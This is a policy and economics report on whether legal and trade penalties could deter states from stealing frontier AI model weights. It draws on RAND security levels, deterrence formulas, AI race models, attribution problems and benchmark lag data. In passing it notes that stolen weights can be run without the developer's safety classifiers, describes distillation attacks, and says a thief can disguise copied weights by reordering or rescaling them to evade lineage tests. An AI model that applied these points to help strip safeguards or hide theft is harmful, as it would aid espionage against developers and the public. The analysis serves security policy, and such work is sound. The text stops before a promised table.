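# Would Punishment Deter a State from Stealing Frontier AI Model Weights?

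## Model weights, the states that might steal them, and the penalties available

Model weights are the learned numbers inside a trained AI model. Anyone who has a full set can run and alter the model without the developer's consent. That makes the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at the time) an obvious target for espionage, including by governments. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has several legal ways to punish such a theft, from criminal charges to cutting off the supply of advanced chips. Whether any of them would deter a state that badly wants the model is an open question. No theft of this kind is publicly known, so the penalties have never been tested.

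### What a thief would be copying

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies those numbers by its weights through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's computers feed the model enormous amounts of text, measure how wrong each prediction is, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the final weights encode the model's abilities, and they are stored in files. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the weights "the essence of the AI's intelligence and capability" in *Activating ASL3 protections*.

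Model weights are cheap to copy and very expensive to produce. RAND (2024), a US research institute with long ties to national security work, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids that expense, as well as the data collection and algorithmic work behind the training run. According to RAND, the thief then needs only compute and the model's architecture. Compute is the chips and processing time to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture is the arrangement of the model's layers, which an attacker might work out from the structure of the weights.

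Many of the restraints on a commercial model are separate from its weights, so someone who steals the weights does not take the restraints with them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, points out that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. The difference is that Anthropic runs Fable 5 with broader classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. Someone who stole the files could run them without the classifiers, and Anthropic would not see the traffic.

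Stealing a model's weights does not give a state the people and methods that will produce the developer's next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats this know-how as a separate target for spies and notes that weights reveal only some of it. It also reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of language-model performance roughly every eight months. A state that stole only the weights would therefore have a model that becomes outdated as the field advances.

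Theft here means taking the weight files. Distillation is a different method, in which a copier sends many prompts to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers. The copier must still supply a base model and pay for training, but its model gains some of the original's abilities without access to the weights. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the copy then measurably improves at tasks such as coding or offensive hacking. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that US agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation in 2026. RAND's catalogue of attacks also lists model extraction, an attempt to recover the weights themselves, which is far more ambitious than imitating the model's behavior.

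Downloading an open-weight model isn't theft, because the developer has published the files for anyone to take. China has embraced such models, and researchers quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) think this is narrowing its gap with the United States. Stolen weights are worth only as much as they add to the best model a state could build, distil or download through legal and semi-legal routes.

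### Five levels of security, five kinds of attacker

RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation and defines a matching security level for each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same scale in 2026.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Assumed people and time | Assumed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
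| 2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary business | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top priority | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

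Insiders fit awkwardly in the third row because a disgruntled researcher has little money but extensive access. RAND put them there because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a criminal gang.

A system at levels 1 to 4 can "likely" stop the attacker its level is defined against, or most of that attacker's operations, but a level 5 system is defined only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the strongest states, and that developing and deploying the missing measures might take around five years.

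The fourth row may matter more than the fifth for deterrence. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 operations of that size a year, so an attempt on an AI company would not need to be a rare, major project. The $10 million ceiling is a small fraction of what even GPT-4 cost to train. RAND cautions that such figures overstate what a state spends on one more target, because it has already paid for its tools and infrastructure and can reuse them. RAND's indications of scale are rough. It cites a remark by Christopher Wray, then FBI director, implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and an alleged North Korean cyber budget of $400 million to $800 million.

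### How well the leading companies protect their weights

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, a summary of the story, that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the National Security Council and has looked closely at how the two firms handle security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently verify the report.

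Anthropic disputed the story's description of the assessments, saying RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the precision of the rating, since an outsider cannot see how well a company segments its network or who can approve access to the weights. It does less to undermine the broad conclusion, most of which Anthropic had conceded itself. According to ai.rud.is's account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company's current protections target criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that chain together novel "zero-day" attacks, which exploit software flaws that the defenders do not yet know about. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, meets that higher standard. RAND's level 3 is supposed to handle insiders, so excluding sophisticated ones is fairly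 consistent with a rating of "just below" that level.

Anthropic does list real controls, including a requirement that two people approve any access to the weights and a cap on how fast data can leave the network. The cap slows theft because a frontier model's files can run to terabytes. At an illustrative limit of 10 megabits per second, copying out two terabytes would take more than 18 days, which gives defenders time to notice. But the public version of the report redacts caveats on six of the ten listed controls, so an outsider cannot tell how much to trust them.

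Moving from there to level 4 or 5 could slow the development of new models, because the measures Rosen lists in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) include isolating systems from outside networks and restricting what employees can access. A company in a commercial race therefore has reason to delay these measures. Meanwhile, the August report predicts that stealing weights will become relatively more attractive as developers check their customers more strictly and make distillation harder.

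The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international panel of experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of frontier weights as of December 2025, and the main disclosures of 2026 have not changed that. The September warning from US agencies was about distillation, and the Financial Times story was about vulnerability. In April 2026 contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and reached Mythos Preview, then among its most capable, but they could only send it prompts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* states that "Nobody took model weights". The nearest precedents are leaks. RAND counts one known case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of a leading model of the day leaked and could not be recovered: Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company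 Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak was traced to a foreign intelligence service.

The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened, though it is somewhat better evidence that no state has yet been publicly punished for one. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions persist for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the public never hears about the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they know of.

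### The penalties, and whom they hit

An **indictment** is a formal criminal charge that a grand jury approves on evidence from Justice Department prosecutors. In practice, it names people or companies, never the state behind them, and a defendant whose home country refuses extradition may never stand trial. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer charged with taking AI trade secrets, could be arrested because he lived in California. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing trade secrets for a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison, and a convicted organisation faces a fine of up to $10 million or three times the value of the secret, whichever is greater.

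The Commerce Department's **Entity List** names foreign organisations that may receive controlled US goods only under a licence, which the department often presumes it will refuse. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury adds names by majority vote. A listing applies only to the named firm, institute or government body, so other organisations in the same country can keep buying.

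The Treasury imposes **blocking sanctions** under emergency powers that the president invokes by executive order. They freeze the target's assets within US jurisdiction and bar Americans from dealing with the target, which also shuts it out of most dollar payments. The target is usually a person, firm or agency, but the United States has also blocked entire governments, including those of Iran and North Korea.

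The **Protecting American Intellectual Property Act**, in force since January 2023, requires the president to report regularly to Congress on foreign people and organisations that knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of US trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. The president must impose at least five of twelve measures on each organisation named, including asset freezes and addition to the Entity List, but can waive them in the national interest. Because the act covers those who knowingly benefit from theft, it could apply to an AI company that knowingly accepted stolen weights from its country's intelligence service, even if the company hacked no one.

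**Chip export controls** require a licence to send advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to certain countries. The Commerce Department writes the rules, though in practice the White House makes the decisions. The controls affect every buyer in the target country, so they come closest of the five measures to penalizing the state itself. But the United States has restricted these sales to China since October 2022 for reasons unrelated to any theft of weights, and has since tightened and loosened the terms more than once. Only a further tightening, or the loss of an expected loosening, would count as a marginal penalty, meaning a loss the state suffers because of the theft, beyond the restrictions it would face anyway.

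### Showing that a model came from stolen weights

Before officials can charge or list a culprit, they need attribution, which means establishing which state or organisation carried out the theft. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while the Entity List committee needs only reasonable cause for its belief, based on specific facts. Evidence can come from traces of the break-in and from the model that turns up afterwards.

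Lineage detection means testing whether one model derives from another. If investigators can obtain the suspect weights, they can compare them directly with the original's. Models trained separately from different random starting points have largely unrelated weights even where they behave alike, whereas a stolen copy still closely resembles its parent after some further training. A thief can disguise the copy by reordering or rescaling its internal parts without changing its behaviour, so the better tests look for patterns that survive these changes. If investigators can only send the suspect model prompts, they have less evidence. They can compare its answers to very unusual prompts with the original's, or try a secret phrase that the developer had trained the original to answer in a peculiar way. Heavy retraining may remove these signs, and similar answers could also come from distillation,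 which is a different act and perhaps not a crime. Even a perfect match shows only where a model came from, not who took it. Outsiders also cannot test a stolen model that a state runs only inside its own classified networks.

That last case is probably the one a deterrent most needs to cover. A government considering theft would weigh how much better the stolen model is than anything it could otherwise get, and how many months that lead would last, against the chance that someone traces the theft and what it would then lose that it has not already lost. If it believes that the next few models could bring decisive capability, meaning AI strong enough to give its holder a lasting military or economic advantage that rivals cannot undo, it might accept severe punishment for even a few months' lead.

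## Formal models: when a threatened penalty outweighs the value of theft

Economists have a standard way to compare the gain from an offence with the risk of punishment. Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by putting their time and money into something else. In Becker's notation, an offender gains Y from the crime, and with probability p a court convicts and imposes a punishment equivalent to losing f. The offender's expected utility is then

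p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

where U converts money into satisfaction. For someone indifferent to risk, who minds a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 exactly as much as a certain loss of $100, this reduces to Y − p·f, the gain minus the average punishment.

Adapting this to a state and a set of model weights takes two changes, because a hacking operation costs money and can fail. Let s be the chance that the operation succeeds, V the value of the weights to the thief, and K the cost of the operation. Let d be the chance that the victim detects the theft, blames the right state and punishes it, and L the loss from that punishment. A state that is indifferent to risk steals when

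s·V > K + d·L

To deter it, L must therefore exceed (s·V − K)/d.

In Becker's model, an offender compares the crime with the best alternative. V is therefore only the value the weights add over the best model the state could have without stealing, and L is only the penalty the theft adds.

In this formula, doubling the chance of punishment has exactly the same effect as doubling its size. Becker reported that people with judicial experience tend to think the chance matters more. For a state, which matters more depends on its leaders' attitude to risk. Leaders who like taking risks may disregard a severe but unlikely penalty, while those who dread a very large loss would give it more weight than the formula does.

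### Putting a value on the weights

Part of V comes from ordinary uses, such as writing better software or speeding up research, and it shrinks as other models catch up. If these uses are worth v0 a month at first and that figure halves every h months, their total value is v0·h/ln 2, or about 1.44·v0·h.

Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives a reason to expect this kind of decay. In the paper, a sophisticated adversary can get an adequate substitute for a withheld model by several routes, including its own research, distillation, a foreign release and theft. Each route succeeds at a constant yearly rate, and the rates add up. The combined baseline rate of 0.95 a year implies an average wait of just over a year and an even chance of a substitute within nine months. If a stolen model stops being useful once a substitute arrives, its expected monthly value halves about every nine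 months. Commey assumed the baseline rate. It also includes theft, so the half-life would be somewhat longer for a state deciding whether to steal.

The rest of V is the race term, Δq·W, where W is the value to the state of winning a race to decisive capability and Δq is how much the stolen weights raise its chance of winning.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the weights are worth $1 billion a month at first, with a half-life of six months. The operation costs $1 billion and has an even chance of success, and the chance of punishment is 0.3. The ordinary value comes to about $8.7 billion. Half of that, minus the cost, is $3.3 billion, and dividing by 0.3 gives a minimum penalty of about $11 billion. If the weights also add one percentage point to the state's chance of winning a race that it values at $10 trillion, V rises by $100 billion and the minimum penalty rises to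 about $178 billion.

| Change to the example | Minimum penalty without a race | Minimum penalty with a race |
|---|---|---|
| None | $11 billion | $178 billion |
| Chance of punishment falls from 0.3 to 0.15 | $22 billion | $356 billion |
| Chance of punishment falls from 0.3 to 0.03 | $111 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| Chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.25 | $4 billion | $87 billion |
| Half-life rises from 6 to 12 months | $26 billion | $192 billion |
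| Cost of the operation falls from $1 billion to $10 million | $14 billion | $181 billion |
| Δq rises from 0.01 to 0.05 | does not apply | $844 billion |

Without a race, the half-life matters a great deal, and good security could deter theft on its own. If the operation cost more than about $4.3 billion, theft would lose money on average even if nobody punished it. But the example's assumed cost of $1 billion already favors the defender, since it matches RAND's ceiling for a top-priority operation.

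In a race, the required penalty depends mainly on Δq, W, the chance of success and the chance of punishment. The half-life and the cost of the operation hardly matter. The race term exceeds the ordinary value once the state thinks the weights raise its chance of winning by about one in 1,150. A government probably couldn't estimate its chances that precisely, so two advisers working from the same intelligence reports could disagree about the required penalty by a factor of ten or more.

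### Where the race term comes from

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, then picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that is worth 0 to everyone. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e stands for enmity.

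Armstrong and colleagues found that more enmity always raises the risk of disaster and that adding teams usually does. Knowledge of capabilities can also raise it. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, their formulas give a one-half chance of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability, and a two-thirds chance if both teams know both capabilities. When all capabilities are known, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the level of enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, for example, a lead of 0.6 means a safety level of 0.6.

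In this model, the most capable team always wins when capabilities are public, so a thief that visibly narrows the gap without closing it gains no chance of winning and only makes the leader take fewer precautions. Visibly drawing level is worse, because the leader's safety level then falls to zero. If the theft stays secret, the leader thinks it is still well ahead and keeps its precautions, so the thief can overtake it by taking fewer. The race therefore gives a state a reason to steal only if it can hide the theft, and hiding it also makes punishment less likely.

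*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the unrealistic guarantee that the better team wins. Its two states face the same trade-off between safety and speed, but luck also affects who wins. A state whose performance is ahead of its rival's by g wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m·g)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 each state has an even chance, and at very high m even a tiny lead makes winning almost certain.

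This formula gives a way to calculate Δq. In a fairly decisive race (m = 10) with both states' safety choices held fixed, a laggard that cuts its deficit from 0.5 to 0.4 raises its chance of winning from 0.7% to 1.8%, close to the one-percentage-point gain in the invented example. A state that trails by 0.1 and draws level raises its chance from 27% to 50%. With that 23-point gain, the minimum penalty in the example rises from $178 billion to about $3.9 trillion. At m = 1, the same move gains only 2.5 points. So a state is hardest to deter when it is a close second in a race where small leads matter.

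Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer than private knowledge does, except when decisiveness is high (in one case they plotted, the switch came at m = 6). States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut corners when they discover they are close. The paper treats a world where espionage makes secrecy impossible as one of public knowledge, so spying that only reveals who is ahead could make some races safer. Stealing weights also changes who is ahead and gives a copy of the model to a second state that can have accidents. Their results suggest that this is dangerous too, because risk rises with the share of overall safety that depends on the eventual loser.

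A related model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, gives another reason to worry about theft by a laggard. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader, which stolen weights could help it do.

W is even harder to estimate than Δq, and it need not be positive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two states in which the costs of uncontrolled superintelligence can outweigh the benefits of winning. A government that believed this would have little reason to steal weights to race, though it might still want them for ordinary uses. Fear can also raise W. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), one state is about to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival does not know whether it would use that advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. The leader can try to signal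 restraint to avoid a preventive attack. By the same reasoning, a leader that looked threatening would raise the value its rival places on not losing, which would raise the penalty needed to prevent theft.

### Secret use and the chance of punishment

The 0.3 in the example is the probability that the victim notices the theft, works out who did it and then acts. A two-in-three chance at each step gives a d of about 0.3. If the chance at each step is one in two, d falls to 0.125, and the minimum penalty in the race case rises to $427 billion.

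Detecting the theft may be the step most likely to fail. If an intelligence agency uses the stolen model only on a closed network, to look for software flaws or speed up weapons research, lineage tests don't help, and investigators depend on traces of the break-in, intercepted messages or a defector.

States have missed much more visible attacks. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, describe the Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. European security researchers eventually found the worm.

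Secrecy reduces the value of theft, since the thief can't sell a hidden model or share it widely. Suppose secret use keeps only 40% of the ordinary value but cuts the chance of punishment from 0.3 to 0.05. In the example without a race, the minimum penalty is then about $15 billion, compared with $11 billion for open use. If secrecy leaves the race term unchanged, the minimum penalty is about $1 trillion. A penalty large enough to stop a state from using stolen weights openly might only lead it to use them secretly.

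In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about identifying the culprit. They write that the US government generally succeeds in tracing major cyber operations to their source, though proof it can show the public is harder to obtain. That record is encouraging for attribution, but it can't include operations that nobody noticed.

Baliga and colleagues modelled several potential attackers and a defender who sees only noisy evidence and so may punish an innocent state by mistake. An attacker in their model compares the gain from attacking with the increase in its risk of punishment, so d alone is not quite the right measure. If a state in the example expects a 10% chance of punishment even when it steals nothing, only the other 20 percentage points deter it. The minimum penalty then rises from $11 billion to $17 billion without a race, and from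 $178 billion to $267 billion with one.

In Baliga and colleagues' model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more as well. As an example of one attacker hiding behind another, they cite the hack of the 2018 Winter Olympics, which US officials attributed to Russian military intelligence working through North Korean internet addresses. In the model, deterrence can also weaken when the defender gets better at detecting attacks whose source is hard to identify, or when it pursues too much certainty about who is responsible.

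Slow detection can also make theft more valuable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models states that might break an agreement on AI. The first state to defect has close to an even chance of winning the race that follows if others spot the breach quickly, but its chance may be much higher if it can build a large lead first. A thief that stays hidden for a year could likewise have both a smaller d and a larger Δq.

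### Would the victim carry out the threat?

By the time the victim discovers the theft, the thief has the weights, and no sanction can guarantee that every copy is deleted. Punishment also harms the punisher, for instance through lost exports or retaliation. A thief that expects the victim to weigh these harms after the theft may conclude that the threat is a bluff, which makes d small even if attribution is perfect.

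Nuclear deterrence deals with this through the second strike, a retaliatory attack that the victim can still launch after absorbing the first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares nuclear deterrence with a race to artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities. In the nuclear case, a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive, because a state that waits can expect to survive. In the AI race, waiting does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, since a rival may cause one anyway, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision. The AI race also has no second strike, and a thief that used stolen weights to reach decisive capability might be beyond punishment. L would then fall only on thieves that still lose the race.

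A state might punish a theft to build a reputation for retaliating, even if the penalty also hurts the state itself. Baliga and colleagues assume that a defender who knows the culprit wants to retaliate, but they give reasons why this might be true: retaliation can interrupt a continuing attack, satisfy a desire for revenge, or discourage the next attacker. An AI developer has a next model to protect, and other states are watching, so the penalty could eventually do the punishing state more good than harm by deterring later thefts. This argument is weaker if both sides expect the next few models to decide the race, because there would be few later thefts to deter.

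Governments can also commit in advance to punishing theft. Gekker and colleagues report that experts from industry, government and civil society put a national deterrence strategy among the top ten priorities for AI security. They write that the United States currently has no declared consequences for stealing weights. They propose a detailed internal policy and a vaguer public one, because a rigid promise could force the government to escalate or make it look weak. Publicly marking AI systems as strategic assets could also draw attention to how valuable and vulnerable they are.

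IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that the White House publicly state which legal powers it would use against distillers and how it would enforce them. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a bill that a House committee advanced in April 2026 would create a public list of those responsible for model extraction attacks and authorise sanctions against them. The bill would make the threat clearer but not automatic, because someone would still have to decide whether to impose the sanctions.

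Baliga and colleagues found that a defender does better if it can commit to its response beforehand, but that it should sometimes commit to less retaliation when the evidence is ambiguous. It should concentrate on the adversaries that are easiest to deter, who are not necessarily the most aggressive. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) showed that a defender that cannot attribute attacks reliably can sometimes deter an attacker without committing to a response, just by signalling its ability to retaliate.

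A third approach is to end the penalty when the thief stops using the weights. This gives the punisher something to gain after the theft and the thief a reason to stop. In the invented example, the ordinary value of the weights has fallen to $500 million a month after six months. If the thief were certain to face a penalty slightly above that each month, further use would be unprofitable, and the penalty would be much smaller than $11 billion. But by then the thief has already collected half the total ordinary value, and it keeps whatever it learned from the model. The punisher also needs a way to check that use has stopped, which brings back the original detection problem. Threats to sabotage the thief's computing facilities would not rely on its cooperation, but they would carry a much greater risk of escalation.

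### When costs fall

The theft condition describes a single decision, while *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND framework published in August, describes change over time. In the framework, each actor compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. After a capability is first demonstrated, it becomes cheaper to reproduce as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More actors then want it than the authorities are willing to tolerate, and stopping them takes increasing work, possibly more than the authorities can sustain. Controls can therefore weaken even if policy doesn't change.

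Measures that raise the cost of acquisition, such as export controls, therefore provide limited time. Sytsma recommends using that time to build defences and to control the other things an actor needs to turn a model into a weapon. Enforcement methods can extend it if their costs grow slowly as the number of actors to monitor increases.

As costs fall, a state can wait and build its own version more cheaply, which reduces V and makes stealing less attractive. But a cheaper model next year is of no use to a state that thinks the race will be over by then. Sytsma also notes that raising costs changes the decision only for actors close to the margin. The same is true of a penalty. In the example, a $20 billion penalty deters a state that wants the weights for ordinary purposes but not one that believes in the race. The Center for Data Innovation similarly warns that sanctions on state-backed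 distillation could become just "the cost of doing business".

### Inputs that nobody has measured

A model like this can show which beliefs would make a penalty sufficient, but not whether any government holds them. Commey tested how much the answer to a related question, whether to release a model's weights or withhold them, depended on the assumptions. Each of the four policies in the study was best for some of the possible inputs, and how often each was best depended strongly on the limits chosen for the input range. The theft condition is at least as sensitive to its assumptions, since raising Δq from 0.001 to 0.05 raises the minimum penalty from about $28 billion to $844 billion.

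Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and suggest people's confidence about the pace of research as a rough guide. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long the work would take, and secrecy and spending had increased sharply. This measure helps explain a race afterwards, but it would be much harder to use during one, because governments often misjudge their rivals. In 1957 the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

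Outsiders may never learn a government's private estimate of W. The half-life is the easiest input to check, because anyone can compare when a frontier model reached a given score with when a rival or open-weight model matched it.

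## Benchmark measurements: how quickly a stolen model falls behind

Capability lag is the number of months between one group of models reaching a level of ability and another group matching it. It gives a rough idea of how fast stolen weights lose their value. Most recent estimates fall between three and ten months, depending on which models and abilities researchers compare.

### Turning test scores into months

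A single benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions or tasks, can't track progress for long, because strong models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index treats a model's expected result on a benchmark as

σ(α·(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Estimating all these numbers together puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

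If each group of models' best score so far is plotted against time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the two groups' lines. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024, a lag of 14 months.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months). At times there was no gap. For several weeks in 2024, for example, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B scored as high as the best closed model. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag at four months, or eight points. Using data up to December 2025, it found that Chinese models had trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

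The four-month lag for open models and the seven-month lag for Chinese models largely describe the same models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. For the 2026 estimate of four months, Epoch randomly resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous to the follower, and requiring the open model's best estimate to be higher would have raised the lag to six months. The US-China comparison counted a follower as level only if it was within one point.

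Even six months may underestimate the lag on real work. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders can't see, plausibly because the models' developers tune them harder for the public ones. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, the lag was roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Faulty hosting may explain some of that difference, since testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose errors can lower a model's score.

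### The lag in hacking ability

Hacking is one of the likelier uses for a stolen model, and two governments have directly tested how well models do it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in the attack as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

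By October the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that, on a version of the ECI built to measure hacking ability, GLM-5.3 scored at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The gap looked much wider in July, when AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They gave it 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and asked it to build working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while leading US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 never ran code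 of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The US models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The testers had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, so their scores are a fair guide to what a thief would get.

A gap in scores doesn't convert neatly into months. On the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and the best US models averaged 28.5, but Kimi K3 completed all 32 in one of its ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) states that no model had done this before Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April. Kimi K3 was therefore about three months behind in date of first success. It was further behind in reliability, since the best closed models had by then succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar catch-up on another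 hacking benchmark. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it at the end of 2025, closed models recorded their first successes in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has since done the same.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at building attacks. If copying a model's answers passes on little of this skill, stolen weights would be more useful to a state's hackers than the general lag implies, because the weights contain the full skill.

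Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. The two models performed about equally, so Moonshot matched Mythos 5 four months after its release, or five months counting to the publication of Kimi's weights. Neither model completed the hardest network, and Mythos 5 isn't Anthropic's most capable model. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed about the same since July.

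Moonshot had also said it reduced the model's offensive hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If the reduction had any effect, Moonshot may have a stronger version than the one AISI tested, and the Chinese government might be able to get it without stealing anything.

### Losing the lead without losing the abilities

A stolen model falls behind newer models but keeps all its abilities. A model that was the best in the world in June can still do everything in December that it could do then, even if five better ones have appeared.

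Some uses of a stolen model depend on how it compares with the models rivals have. A spy agency looking for unknown software flaws competes with defenders looking for the same flaws, and defenders with a better model will probably find and fix many of them first. The same goes for a company trying to outsell the leading developers, or an army planning against an opponent with newer AI. Other uses need only a certain level of ability. A model that is good enough to translate intercepted messages, sort surveillance footage or write convincing scam emails remains useful for those tasks after better models come out.

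Hacking can also fall into this group if the target is slow to update. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. It was six or seven months behind the best closed models at the time, but it only had to build the attacks before users received the fixes.

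Anyone can download GLM-5.3, however, so a state would gain little by stealing a better model for that job. A stolen model can therefore lose value even when its abilities don't decline. For a theft to stay valuable longer, the state needs to use the model for a job that freely available models still can't do, or to produce a result that stays useful after the model is outdated, such as hidden access to a foreign network or a finished weapon design.

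The earlier invented example used a six-month half-life for the added value. If the added value instead falls in a straight line to zero over the seven-month lag, the minimum penalty drops from $11 billion to $2.5 billion without a race, but only from $178 billion to $169 billion with a race.

### How many months a theft saves

Suppose a follower is seven months behind the leader, both improve at the same constant pace, and the follower can run whatever it steals. Stealing a model on release day saves the follower seven months, the time it would have needed to build an equally good one. If the leader finished the model six months before release, stealing it as soon as it was finished saves 13 months. Stealing it three months after release saves only four months.

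The result changes if only the leader speeds up. In the right-hand column below, the leader doubles its pace from month 0 while the follower keeps its original pace.

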